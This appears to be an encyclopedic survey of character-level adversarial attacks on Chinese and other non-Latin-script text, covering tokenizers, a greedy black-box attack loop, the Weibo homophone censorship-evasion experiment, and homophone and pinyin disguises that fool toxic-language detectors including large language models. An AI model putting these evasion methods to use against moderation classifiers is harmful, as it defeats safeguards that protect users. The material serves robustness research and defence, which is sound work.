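# Character-level adversarial attacks on Chinese and other non-Latin-script text

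## Writing systems, text encoding and how an attack works

A character-level adversarial attack changes a few characters in a text so that a computer program misclassifies it but people still read the same message. The program is usually a text classifier, which assigns a label to a text, such as "spam" or "not spam", or "positive review" or "negative review". Online platforms run classifiers on comments and advertisements, and people respell forbidden messages to get past them. The altered text is an adversarial example if the program gets it wrong and human readers still give it the original meaning and label.

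Much of the early research dealt with English, where an attacker can drop a letter, swap two, or type a zero for an o. Chinese is written with thousands of characters instead of letters, and without spaces between words. Many of the characters sound alike or look alike, and many can be split into smaller characters. Korean, Arabic, Hindi and Tibetan have their own weak points, which depend on what a written unit contains in each script and on how computers store it.

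### What one written unit holds

Linguists sort scripts by the unit of language that a sign stands for. Comrie explains in *Writing Systems* that the letters of an alphabet stand for phonemes, or single speech sounds, so the three letters of "rat" stand for three sounds.

A Chinese character represents a syllable and usually carries meaning too. Most characters consist of components, and in the most common type one component hints at the meaning and another at the sound. For example, 妈 (mā, "mother") joins 女 ("woman") to 马 (mǎ, "horse"), which is there only for its pronunciation. Attackers can therefore exploit a character's sound, overall shape or components. They also have a very large number of substitutes to choose from. The Unicode Consortium's *Introduction* to version 17.0 of its standard for encoding text counts 97,680 Chinese characters, while *Enhancing Model Robustness by Incorporating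 Adversarial Knowledge into Semantic Representation* (Li, Du et al., 2021) puts the number in common use at about 3,500. The rest rarely or never appear in a model's training data, and some of them closely resemble common characters.

Korean groups its letters, called jamo, into square blocks, one per syllable. Each block has a leading consonant and a vowel, and often a trailing consonant. For example, 한 (han) contains ㅎ, ㅏ and ㄴ. Unicode provides 11,172 ready-made blocks, and a simple formula converts between a block and its letters.

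Arabic letters mainly represent consonants. Short vowels are optional marks above or below the letters, and everyday text mostly omits them, so readers tell from context whether كتب is *kataba* ("he wrote") or *kutub* ("books"). Adding the marks changes the stored text but not the word. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms*, vowel marks are separate characters, while the similar-looking dots that distinguish one consonant from another are part of the letter. A program that strips all marks from Arabic text will therefore remove the vowel marks but keep the dots.

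In Hindi and most other Indic scripts, a bare consonant letter includes a vowel, so क reads *ka*. A vowel sign, or matra, replaces that vowel, as in कि (*ki*), and another sign, the virama, removes it. According to ICANN (2025), the body that coordinates internet domain names, the virama also joins consonants into a conjunct, generally of two to four letters and rarely five. The conjunct क्ष (*kṣa*) looks like one shape on the screen, but the computer stores it as three characters (क, the virama and ष), so deleting the virama splits the conjunct into two separate letters.

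### From the screen to tokens

A character's visible shape is its glyph. The computer represents the character as a number, its code point. UTF-8, the predominant encoding on the web, writes that number as one to four bytes. The Chinese character 加 (jiā, "add") has the code point U+52A0 and takes three bytes in UTF-8.

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test set of visually altered Chinese text, uses this character to illustrate two alterations. Character splitting writes the components 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth") side by side as separate characters. Cross-script substitution uses the Japanese katakana signs カ and ロ instead, which look much like the two components. A third alteration would be to substitute a homophone, such as 家 (jiā, "home").

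| Form | What links it to 加 | Code points | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 加 | (original) | U+52A0 | E5 8A A0 |
| 家 | same sound | U+5BB6 | E5 AE B6 |
| 力口 | same components | U+529B, U+53E3 | E5 8A 9B, E5 8F A3 |
| カロ | similar shape | U+30AB, U+30ED | E3 82 AB, E3 83 AD |

A reader can work out the first row from any of the rows below it, but not by comparing code points, because the four rows have none in common.

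Normalization maps variant encodings to one standard form, but it closes gaps of this kind only where the Unicode standard records how the encodings are related. The Korean block 위 appears in Interscript's *Hangul Syllables c700-c7ff* as the single code point U+C704. A computer can also store it as two jamo, U+110B and U+1171, which normalization can combine into the block. The Unicode Consortium notes in its definition of unified Chinese characters that they have no decomposition mappings, so no normalization form turns 力口 into 加. Normalization also doesn't merge katakana カ with Chinese 力, because they are unrelated characters that only look alike.

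The text then goes to the tokenizer, the program that cuts it into the units a model processes. The tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands to a quarter of a million entries, which its makers derive from a sample of text, mostly by frequency. Each entry has a number, and the model has a learned vector for each number. The tokenizer can handle an altered form badly in several ways.

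The crudest way to handle text outside a tokenizer's vocabulary is to replace it with the unknown token, a single placeholder. Pramod (2026), in *Efficiency Measured in English*, ran sentences in eleven Indic scripts through the tokenizer of mBERT, Google's older multilingual language model. Its vocabulary contains no characters of Odia, a script of eastern India, and 87.9% of the tokens it returned for Odia text were the placeholder. When two different words are both replaced this way, the model receives the same input for each, and no later processing can recover them. An attacker who alters a telling word so that it falls outside the vocabulary has in effect deleted it for the model, though people can still read it.

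Other tokenizers fall back to raw bytes. The small language model TinyLlama has no Odia characters in its vocabulary either, and Pramod found that 93.6% of its tokens for Odia were single bytes. This preserves the information but uses roughly three tokens per character and gives the model no word structure to build on. Byte fallback is now the norm. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared fourteen tokenizers, and those of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 all have it. *TokEval* (2026), a set of measures for tokenizers, includes the rate at which characters are split between tokens, and notes that this happens disproportionately often to Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters.

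Even when the vocabulary covers every piece, the pieces can be wrong. In a comparison by Altıntaş and colleagues, a misplaced space in the Turkish phrase for "day count" made several tokenizers return fragments with little meaning. Rare characters have vectors that were barely updated during training. The split form 力口 is arguably worse than either, since both halves are common characters with well-trained vectors, for "strength" and "mouth", and the tokens show no sign of tampering.

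To isolate the tokenizer's effect on accuracy, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters that differed, by design, only in their tokenizers. They tested the models on forty easy multiple-choice questions in five languages, with many variants of each. Adding the optional vowel marks to questions in Farsi, which uses the Arabic script, reduced accuracy by 41% on average relative to the unmarked questions. The model that works directly on bytes did no better, losing 42%. Model size also made little difference. Versions of one model with 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22% on average across all the kinds of variation. Normalization did help where Unicode records which plain character a variant corresponds to. On English text in decorative Unicode letters, the average loss was 53%, but the one tokenizer that maps such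 letters to plain ones lost only 11%. With only forty questions, differences of a few points between tokenizers deserve little weight, but the drop for Farsi vowel marks is too large to dismiss for that reason.

### The attack as a search

Write *f* for the classifier, *x* for a text that it labels correctly, and *f(x)* for that label. The attacker looks for an altered text *x′* such that

*f(x′)* ≠ *f(x)*, while readers give *x′* the same label as *x*.

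An untargeted attack can produce any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Checking the first condition takes one query. Checking the second requires human readers, which is impractical for a program that tries thousands of variants, so attacks use a substitute. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018), an attack on English, required a computed similarity between *x* and *x′* to stay above a threshold. For Chinese, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Generation of Adversarial Readable Chinese Texts*, restricted the attack to kinds of change that they expected readers to cope with, and tested a sample on readers afterwards.

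A black-box attack sees only the model's outputs, typically a label with a confidence score. The usual procedure is a greedy loop:

1. Query the model with *x* and note its confidence in the current label.
2. Delete one unit of the text (a word or a character), query again, and put the unit back. The drop in confidence is the importance of that unit. Do this for every unit.
3. Take the most important unit, generate substitutes for it, and query the model with each.
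4. If the label flips, stop. Otherwise keep the substitute that lowered confidence most and go on to the next unit.

Suppose a review reads 房间很好, "the room is very good", and a classifier calls it positive with a confidence of 0.95. Without 房间 ("room") the confidence is 0.94, without 很 ("very") 0.91, and without 好 ("good") 0.58. The importance scores are therefore 0.01, 0.04 and 0.37, so the loop starts with 好. Splitting 好 into its components gives 女子. If the confidence in "positive" then falls to 0.46, the two-label classifier switches to "negative" and the search ends.

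Liu and colleagues instead try every important word in each round and make only the single best change before starting the next. Both versions need a modest number of queries. For a text of twenty words, the ranking takes 21 queries, and one pass with five substitutes per word takes at most 100 more. The loop depends on the confidence scores. If a service returns only a label, deleting a word usually changes nothing that the attacker can see, and if it limits the number of queries, the attacker may reach the limit before finding a change that works. If the attacker has access to the model's internals (the white-box case), gradients replace the deletions in step 2. In Chinese, a word-level attack must first run a program that guesses where the word boundaries are.

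### Success rate, perturbation rate and readers

Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack causes the classifier to get wrong. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 texts right and the attack flips 720 of those, the success rate is 720/900, or 80%. The 100 texts that the classifier already got wrong are excluded from this rate, but they count as errors in its accuracy under attack, which is 180/1,000, or 18%.

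Perturbation rate is the share of characters in a text that the attack changes. Changing three characters in a 40-character text gives a rate of 7.5%. Liu and colleagues average the rate over successful attacks only, which excludes texts on which the attack failed. Other authors report the number of changed words. A text with a low perturbation rate can still be hard to read, because a single changed character may have been essential to the meaning of its sentence.

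Neither number accounts for the second condition of the definition, and without it a high success rate is trivial to reach. An attack could replace "good" with "bad", which ought to change a review's label, or replace every character with gibberish, which leaves no correct label. If readers see a random sample of 200 of the 720 flipped texts and give 150 of them the original label, then about three quarters of the successes meet the full definition of an adversarial example, and the success rate falls from 80% to about 60%.

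Wang and colleagues split the characters of 小肚鸡肠, an idiom for "narrow-minded", so thoroughly that readers have trouble recovering the phrase. A model that fails on such a string has failed at something people also find hard. For their own test set, they therefore checked each substitution by eye, then had two annotators name the original character behind each of 572 altered forms, without any context. Of the 1,144 answers, 99.13% were right. This is strong evidence that single characters remain recoverable, but weaker evidence that someone scrolling past, who hasn't been asked to decode anything, could read a whole sentence in which most characters have changed.

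### Searched attacks, obfuscation and noise

The loop above tunes each text to one model. Much of the evidence on non-Latin scripts comes from texts without this tuning, so those results do not measure the same thing as results from tuned texts.

Rule-based obfuscation applies a fixed list of substitutions without querying the model. Wang and colleagues build their altered texts this way, from a catalogue. The resulting error rate measures how often a model fails on a style of writing, whereas the error rate from a searched attack reflects the best of many attempts against that model. A searched attack will therefore normally look far more damaging on the same classifier. Texts disguised by real users fall between the two, because a person who reposts altered versions of a comment until one stays up is also searching, but slowly and against a filter other than the classifier being tested.

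The distinction can decide whether a defense appears to work. In a 2021 study of Chinese spam and film comments, Li and colleagues put a spelling corrector in front of a small neural classifier. The corrector raised accuracy from 61.8% to 74.3% on 1,000 spam advertisements that users had disguised themselves, and from 62.2% to 71.5% on 1,000 disguised film comments. But when a searched attack could query the classifier and the corrector together, its success rate fell only slightly, from 75.7% to 73.8% on one task and from 75.9% to 71.6% on the other. They attributed this to the corrector, which is itself a model that an attack can fool. The classifiers are of an old type, but the same reasoning applies to newer ones, because a search that includes the defense looks for variants that the defense fails to repair.

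Typing noise arises without an attacker, from slips of the finger, scanning errors, stray spaces and the habits of people without the right keyboard. In tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, such noise lowered the models' accuracy by 15% in English and 21% in the other languages. Typing Chinese questions in pinyin, the standard romanized spelling of Mandarin pronunciation, without tone marks lowered accuracy by 60%. Inserting invisible characters into Chinese text, though it sounds like an attack, had no effect on average.

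Because this much damage can occur without an attacker, the natural baseline for a searched attack is random substitution of the same kind at the same rate. If a search that changes 10% of the characters flips 80% of the labels, and random substitutions flip 60%, most of the result comes from the model's inability to handle unusual text. The search has added the remaining 20 percentage points.

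## Homophones against keyword filters: the Weibo experiment of 2015

Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015), in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, replaced banned words in Chinese posts with randomly chosen strings that sound the same. They tested the altered posts live on Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site similar to Twitter. Earlier research by King, Pan and Roberts had found that such sites first check posts against a list of keywords and then rely on large numbers of human censors. The attack targeted the keyword list, which matches characters rather than sounds.

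The idea came from Weibo's users, who wrote "river crab" (河蟹, héxiè) when they meant censorship because it sounds almost the same as "harmonize" (和谐, héxié), slang for censoring. People still write this way. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) examines how people writing Chinese online reviews use substitutions based on sound and shape to complain without being detected.

### Why Mandarin has so many homophones

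Mandarin has few distinct syllables. Duanmu and Dong, in *Homophone Density and Word Length in Chinese*, put the number at about 1,300 if syllables that differ only in tone count separately, and about 400 if they don't. Middle Chinese, around AD 600, had over 3,000. Dutch has more than 12,000, according to *Masked Syllable Priming Effects in Word and Picture Naming in Chinese*. Most Chinese units of meaning are one syllable long, so many share a pronunciation.

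Li (2012), in *Characterizing Ranked Chinese Syllable-to-Character Mapping Spectrum*, counted the characters that share each syllable in a small dictionary with 9,212 characters and 1,280 toned syllables. The average syllable has 7.4 characters and the median has 5. Only 203 syllables have a single character, while yì has 83. Many of these characters are rare, so everyday writing offers fewer choices. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, count 1,298 toned syllables, so the roughly 3,500 characters in common use average about 2.7 per syllable. Ignoring tone leaves 418 syllables with about 8.4 common characters each, which gives an attacker many more substitutes to choose from.

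北京 (Běijīng, the capital) and 背景 (bèijǐng, "background") differ only in tone. Someone who reads "I'm flying to 背景 on Monday" can sound out the odd word and work out that it means Beijing, but a filter that matches only 北京 misses it. If the operator added 背景 to the list, the filter would also block posts about the background of a photograph or someone's family background.

### A random choice among ranked candidates

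Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues' program looks up the sound of each character in a banned word, ignoring tone, and collects other characters with that sound. In their sample of Weibo posts, 12,166 characters shared 419 sounds, an average of about 29 characters per sound, so a two-character word has roughly 800 possible replacements. The program keeps the twenty replacements with the most common characters and picks one at random each time. Argot, a later attack on Chinese classifiers, also uses near-homophones.

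Common characters are easier to read. They also appear more often in innocent posts, so blocking their combinations removes more of those posts. But the program doesn't use a dictionary, so many of its strings, unlike 背景, have no meaning.

If everyone used the same replacement, the operator would need only one new filter entry to block it. Weibo could react this way. Zhu, Phipps and colleagues (2013), in *The Velocity of Censorship*, followed some 3,500 users whose posts were often deleted, and saw 14 posts containing one newly coined respelling disappear within several minutes of one another, though some were weeks old. Most likely, a censor noticed the respelling and searched for it.

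With twenty equally likely strings, one new entry stops only one post in twenty. More generally, if the list contains *j* of the twenty strings for each banned word, a post with *n* replaced words gets past it with probability

(1 − *j*/20)ⁿ.

If the operator blocks ten of the twenty strings for each word, the filter stops half of the posts with one replaced word and seven eighths of those with three, since one match is enough to block a post. The operator could also run the same program to list all twenty. Because the replacements are chosen at random, the operator has to block all of them to stop every post, and the attack depends on that being impractical.

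Censors can block the replacement for a long phrase without catching many innocent posts, because any particular string of four or more characters is rare in them. The program therefore shortens these replacements, which gives readers fewer clues to the original phrase.

### What happened to the posts

Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues started with 4,441 censored Weibo posts collected by the website Freeweibo. They couldn't see Weibo's keyword list, so they inferred 422 keywords from popular searches on Freeweibo and from strings unusually characteristic of the censored posts. They then selected 608 posts, one for each combination of keywords they found, and submitted each from one of twelve new accounts, both in its original wording and with the keywords replaced by homophones. For 48 hours after each submission, they checked every minute from a separate account whether the post was still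 visible.

| Outcome | Original | Homophones |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Refused immediately | 7 | 10 |
| Accepted but never visible to others | 49 | 22 |
| Visible, then removed individually | 31 | 177 |
| Visible, then lost with the account | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

Slightly more of the altered posts became visible, 576 against 552, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01). The paper's text lists 46 altered posts that failed to appear, but its table implies 32, and only 32 fits the other totals. With 46, the difference would not be significant (p ≈ 0.3).

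In the best-known result, altered posts stayed online three times as long before removal as the originals, an average of 3.94 hours against 1.3. The difference was significant in a rank-based test (p < 0.01). The comparison covers only posts removed individually, 177 altered and 31 original. Most of the originals that disappeared, 195 posts, are excluded because they vanished when Weibo blocked or froze the account that posted them. Those closures may also have distorted the average, because once an account closes, any individual removals that would have come later can't be observed.

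After 48 hours, 239 of the visible altered posts and 226 of the visible originals were gone for any reason, a difference that was not statistically significant. Altered posts were much more likely to be removed individually (p < 0.0001), so the claim that the two kinds were removed at the same rate holds only if account closures are included. There is reasonable evidence of a delay, but none that homophones helped posts survive in the end.

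### What a live platform can reveal

Weibo had several layers of control, which Zhu and colleagues had mapped in 2012. It refused some posts outright and held others for a manual check, telling the user that the servers were synchronizing. One of the researchers' test posts took more than five hours to appear. Other posts were visible only to the people who wrote them. Weibo also searched old posts for new keywords and closed accounts, including more than 300 of the roughly 3,500 that the researchers followed over about two months. A field test captures the combined effect of these controls, including how long a post can spread before someone removes it, whereas a laboratory test would have recorded only the labels from one classifier.

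The experiment can't easily show whether a post disappeared because of a keyword, a human censor, a user complaint or a spam filter, since these look much the same from outside. Weibo refused only 7 of the 608 original posts immediately, so the experiment provides little evidence about keyword blocks that stop posts before publication. It also included no harmless posts from the same accounts, which would have shown how often Weibo removed posts from new accounts anyway.

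More than half of the originals were still visible after two days, although Weibo had censored all of them before. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues suggest that the censors cared less about accounts without followers and about old news. Posts about more recent events were removed more often, which supports the second explanation. Using established accounts would have been more realistic, but it could have endangered their owners.

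The effective sample is also smaller than 1,216 posts, because Weibo closed or froze six of the twelve accounts, and each closure could take down many posts at once. The significance tests treat the posts as independent, so their p-values are probably too small. No one can repeat the experiment under the same conditions, because the keyword lists and the censors' priorities keep changing.

### What readers recovered

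For the comprehension test, 22 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read the altered posts. The instructions, written in Chinese, asked for native speakers and explained that some words had been replaced with homophones. The workers' task was to identify the replacements, guess the original words, and say whether they had difficulty understanding the post. Three workers read each post, for a total of 1,824 readings.

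Workers reported difficulty in 52 readings, or 2.85%. For 605 of the 608 posts, at least two of the three workers reported no difficulty. The claim that readers understood 99% of the posts is based on this second figure, which relies on the workers' own judgment.

Their guesses were much less impressive. Even though the scoring accepted partial matches, they recovered at least half of the original keywords in only 60% of readings, including the 30% in which they recovered all of them. Presumably the rest of the post often conveyed the topic even when the banned word was lost. That may be enough for someone following the news, but it isn't the same as reading the original message.

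The workers' task was harder than reading Weibo in real life because they saw old posts without context and didn't follow the people who wrote them, but it was also easier because they knew there was something to decode and got practice from reading an average of 83 posts each. The experiment also didn't compare the altered posts with the originals, some of which might have confused readers too.

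### The price of blocking every homophone

To estimate the cost of a defense, Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues searched 11.7 million public posts for the homophones of their 422 keywords. They found an average of 5,510 matches per keyword. Scaled up to 100 million posts a day, this comes to about 47,000 innocent posts per keyword, and

422 × 47,000 ≈ 20 million,

or a fifth of everything posted on Weibo. If people had to sort the matches instead, at 50 posts a minute, each keyword would require more than 15 hours of work a day. For all 422 keywords, that is over 800 people working eight-hour shifts.

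Several of these inputs are rough. The figure of 100 million posts comes from a press report of early 2012, while the sample dates from late 2014. Zhu and colleagues assumed the reading speed rather than measuring it. The number of keywords could be far too low. In *根据相关法律法规和政策,部分搜索结果未予显示* (the notice that some search results have been withheld), Ng (2013) tested Weibo's search function with 4,256 keywords from two Chinese chat programs.

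The arithmetic has a bigger problem. The published procedure counts the posts that match any of a keyword's twenty homophones, then divides by twenty, so 47,000 is the number of posts a day that blocking one typical homophone would catch. Blocking all twenty would catch about 940,000 posts a day for an average keyword. Multiplying that by 422 gives almost 400 million, four times the number of posts on the site, because a post that matches several keywords is counted several times. Blocking every homophone of all 422 keywords would actually catch somewhere between about one million and 100 million posts a day, and the figure of 20 million doesn't narrow that range.

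The operator also doesn't have to block every homophone. Blocking a real word such as 背景 would catch many innocent posts, while blocking a meaningless string might catch hardly any. If fifteen of a keyword's twenty homophones were rare, blocking those fifteen would stop three quarters of the posts with one replaced word and few innocent ones. The average doesn't show how often this is possible.

Still, the basic argument is sound. Zhu and colleagues point out that Weibo had to worry about false positives, since users might leave if their innocent posts kept disappearing. Sorting the matches has since become easier. The method in *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) first flags every string that sounds like a word on a list of abusive terms. This catches all the random variants at once, along with innocent words. For example, 干净 (gānjìng, "clean") matches 杠精 (gàngjīng, "troll"),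 because the method also allows for regional accents that merge *n* and *ng*. A language model then compares the original sentence with a version in which the listed word replaces the flagged string, and keeps the flag only if the second version is more probable.

On a set of Chinese posts with abuse disguised by homophones, matching by sound alone found 93% of the disguised characters, but only 11% of the characters it flagged were disguised. Adding the language model raised the share of correct flags to 91% but lowered the share of disguised characters found to 69%. On another dataset, 87% of the flags were correct with matching by sound alone, so the number of false alarms depends heavily on the text and the word list. A language model can now do much of the sorting that the 2015 estimate assigned to people, but Ma and colleagues would still have a person check every flag.

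## Homophones and pinyin against toxic-language detectors

A toxic-language detector is a classifier trained on thousands of human-labelled comments to label new ones as offensive or harmless. Unlike the keyword list in the Weibo experiment, it can still use the rest of the sentence when someone respells a banned word. But it usually gets no direct information about how characters sound, so replacing a word with a homophone or its pinyin removes some of the evidence that the comment is offensive.

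### Separate vectors for the same sound

For *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected comments from the Chinese social media platform RedNote. One reads 我不李姐, literally "I don't Miss Li". 李姐 ("Miss Li") and 理解 ("understand") are both pronounced lǐjiě, so readers take the comment to mean "I don't understand".

A model learns each character's vector, or embedding, from the text around that character. 理 often appears in words about reason or management, while 李 is mostly a surname, so their vectors have little in common. Neither vector needs to encode the characters' shared pronunciation, lǐ, because the model can predict most text without it.

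A detector learns to associate certain characters and words with the label "offensive". When a homophone replaces one of them, the detector loses that evidence and has to rely on the other words in the comment. The new character may even suggest a harmless topic, such as someone's name.

A model can learn to connect the two spellings in two ways. If its training text often has 李姐 where 理解 belongs, it can learn that 李姐 can also mean 理解, as it would learn a slang word. It can also learn pronunciations from dictionaries and language lessons that print characters next to their pinyin, and use those pronunciations to work out what an unfamiliar replacement stands for.

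### Ways of spelling a sound

Guo and colleagues sort replacements by whether people write another character, Latin letters, digits or a mixture in place of the original character. For Latin letters, *CSSBench* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes full pinyin, pinyin initials, and words that mix pinyin and characters.

| Replacement | Written | Intended |
|---|---|---|
| Exact homophone | 李姐 (lǐjiě) | 理解 (lǐjiě, "understand") |
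| Near-homophone | 东百 (dōngbǎi) | 东北 (dōngběi, "the northeast") |
| Full pinyin | beijing | 北京 (Běijīng) |
| Pinyin initials | bj | 北京 (Běijīng) |
| Part pinyin | zhen头 | 枕头 (zhěntou, "pillow") |
| Digits | 88 (bābā) | 拜拜 (bàibài, "bye-bye") |

An exact homophone keeps the whole sound, full pinyin without tone marks loses only the tones, and initials lose nearly everything. For example, "bj" could also stand for 背景 (bèijǐng, "background") or 笔记 (bǐjì, "notes"), so readers must know the abbreviation or guess from context. In a model, letters and digits also have vectors learned from other kinds of text, such as English words and prices.

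*Character-level Adversarial Samples Generation Approach for Chinese Text Classification* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents PGAS, an attack that exploits characters with several readings. For example, 行 is read xíng when it means "go" and háng in the word for "bank". The paper cites a count of 614 such characters with 1,337 readings. PGAS gives each reading its own vector. It finds the important characters by deletion, then replaces the correct reading's vector with that of another reading.

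In tests on three sets of Chinese reviews and posts, PGAS lowered the accuracy of eleven sentiment classifiers by 12 to 29 percentage points, compared with 4 to 17 for an earlier attack that substitutes homophones. However, PGAS alters the pinyin readings and leaves the written characters unchanged, so an ordinary classifier returns the same label. Users submit only the characters, so an attacker would have to alter the readings between submission and classification. The result is relevant to models that take pinyin as an extra input and depend on a program to choose the right readings, but it doesn't show that users could evade a detector this way.

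### Replacing characters by rule

Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ToxiCloakCN*, measured how much homophones and emoji worsen detectors' performance. They took 4,582 comments, about half of them offensive, from ToxiCN, an existing collection from the Chinese sites Zhihu and Tieba. Where possible, they chose harmless comments that contained words from a list of offensive terms, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by finding those words.

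A program then replaced words with homophones from a dictionary until it had changed 30% of the characters in each comment. Xiao and colleagues chose this rate because higher ones made the comments hard to understand and lower ones had too little effect. A second version replaced words with emoji at the same rate. If no emoji matched a word's meaning, the program used one whose Chinese name sounded like the word.

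They tested a list of offensive words, the BERT-based detector COLDetector, and four large language models. They had fine-tuned three of the four models on COLD, another collection of labelled Chinese comments. They gave the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4o, only instructions. The scores below are for instructions in Chinese.

| Detector | Original | Homophones | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLDetector | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.615 |
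| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.649 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.640 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.649 |
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.754 |

These are macro F1 scores. Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of offensive comments that it flags. F1 combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for offensive and harmless comments. Random guessing on this dataset would score about 0.5, so even the original comments were difficult for most of the detectors.

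Homophones lowered every trained detector's score, but by no more than 0.07. The word list's reported score fell from 0.300 to 0.003. The 0.003 can't be a macro F1, since labelling every comment harmless would score 0.33, but it is consistent with a list that finds almost nothing. The trained detectors may have lost so little because the program replaced words throughout the comment and sometimes left the insult intact. The instructions could matter more than the disguise. On the emoji version, GPT-4o scored 0.754 with instructions in Chinese and 0.621 with instructions in English.

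Xiao and colleagues asked two students who regularly use Chinese social media to explain a few of the altered comments, and compared their answers with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o sometimes gave the correct label but misunderstood the comment, so a correct label is weak evidence that a model has worked out what the altered text means. The researchers didn't measure how well people could read the full set of altered comments.

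### Training on disguised comments

If detectors fail because they have rarely seen homophones, an obvious remedy is to train them on some. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, did this with HED-COLD, a set of 10,000 disguised comments made from COLD. They took replacements from the alternatives that Google's Chinese typing software suggests when someone types a word. Some came from typing by sound and others from wubi, a typing method based on the structure of characters, so the set isn't limited to homophones. A second program rearranged some sentences.

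They then used a language model to compare each new sentence with the original, and discarded pairs with a similarity below 0.6. In a sample that people checked, about 96% of the remaining pairs had kept their meaning and tone. But the filter may have removed some of the most effective replacements, because a replacement that makes a detector misclassify a sentence can also make the language model underestimate its similarity to the original.

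Wu and colleagues call their method "homophone-aware pretraining", though in practice it is supervised fine-tuning. They mixed 7,000 disguised comments with 25,726 ordinary ones and trained models to give a disguised comment the same label as its original. The table shows accuracy in percent on ordinary and disguised test comments, for models trained on COLD alone and models trained on the mixture.

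| Model | Ordinary, COLD alone | Ordinary, mixture | Disguised, COLD alone | Disguised, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.3 | 82.1 | 52.4 | 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5 | 82.7 | 72.3 | 85.8 |
| BERT | 81.5 | 82.2 | 80.7 | 82.8 |
| Chinese RoBERTa | 82.4 | 83.8 | 81.4 | 83.7 |

The paper's headline result is a rise in F1 from 0.653 to 0.876 for Qwen2.5-7B on disguised comments, but those two scores probably aren't comparable. The share of comments in the scored class can be calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. It is about 40% before the extra training and 60% after it, which suggests that one score is for offensive comments and the other for harmless ones. Neither share matches the test set as described, in which 51% of comments are offensive.

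Accuracy is not affected by the switched classes, and it shows smaller effects. Before the extra training, the disguises lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point for three of the four models. The training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 13.5 points on disguised comments but also by 9.2 points on ordinary ones, so most of the improvement had little to do with homophones. An ablation, in which Wu and colleagues removed one step of their method at a time, supports this. Without word replacements, the model still reached 80.2% on disguised comments, achieving more than half of the total gain.

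ToxiCloakCN is the better test of the method because its replacements come from a different dictionary. On its homophone version, Wu and colleagues report that their training raised Mistral's F1 from 0.547 to 0.718 and Llama's from 0.599 to 0.702. These starting scores are much lower than the 0.669 and 0.666 that Xiao and colleagues gave in their preprint for the same models. Measured from those higher scores, the gains shrink to about 0.05 and 0.04. The training probably helps with unfamiliar replacements, but by much less than Wu and colleagues report.

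### Disguises from real comments

Guo and colleagues built PCR-ToxiCN from 500 RedNote comments in which users had replaced words themselves, because people choose which word to hide and how, while a program follows a dictionary. Half of the comments were offensive, and half were harmless jokes or typing errors. Three native speakers labelled the comments independently, with high agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.815, where 1 is perfect), and settled disagreements by discussion.

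In 352 comments, users replaced characters with other characters. They used letters in another 87, digits in 32 and a combination of methods in 29. Near-homophones were much more common than exact ones, especially in offensive comments, where they accounted for 211 of 250. Programs that require identical pinyin miss some of these even if they ignore tones, such as replacements based on regional accents that merge *n* and *l*.

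Guo and colleagues tested seven language models without fine-tuning them. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, had the highest F1 for offensive comments, at 0.672. Flagging every comment would have scored 0.667, because half of the comments were offensive. GPT-4o wrongly flagged only 6 of the 250 harmless comments but missed 141 of the 250 offensive ones. Even o3-mini missed 114. The instructions had warned the models that the comments might contain homophones.

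GPT-4o's F1 averaged over both classes was 0.68 on PCR-ToxiCN, where the disguises are natural, and 0.727 on ToxiCloakCN, where they are synthetic. Its score of 0.597 on PCR-ToxiCN covers only offensive comments, so it can't be compared directly with the ToxiCloakCN score. The difference between 0.68 and 0.727 could come from the disguises, the instructions or the comments themselves. Guo and colleagues didn't test the same comments in their normal spelling, so we can't tell how many GPT-4o would have missed anyway.

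The selection of comments may also matter. All of them were publicly visible on a moderated platform, so the sample excludes any that the platform had already removed. The dataset is therefore a good source of disguises that get through, but it can't reliably show how often disguises work.

The dataset also doesn't settle whether near-homophones are harder to detect than exact ones. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 0.710 on near-homophones and 0.485 on exact ones, the opposite of what one might expect. However, F1 tends to be higher when more comments are offensive, and 57% of the comments with near-homophones were offensive, against 30% of those with exact homophones. If the model had caught the same share of offensive comments and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless ones in both groups, it would still have scored about 0.69 on near-homophones and 0.61 on exact ones. The rest of the gap is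 uncertain because only 39 of the comments with exact homophones were offensive.

### Supplying the pinyin

Since a homophone preserves the sound, adding a pinyin transcription to the comment could restore some of the missing evidence. Xiao and colleagues gave models the characters, the pinyin or both, with instructions in English or Chinese. With Chinese instructions, adding pinyin lowered the three fine-tuned models' scores on homophones by 0.02 to 0.03 but raised GPT-4o's from 0.727 to 0.741. The GPT-4o result contradicts their conclusion that adding pinyin hurt every model.

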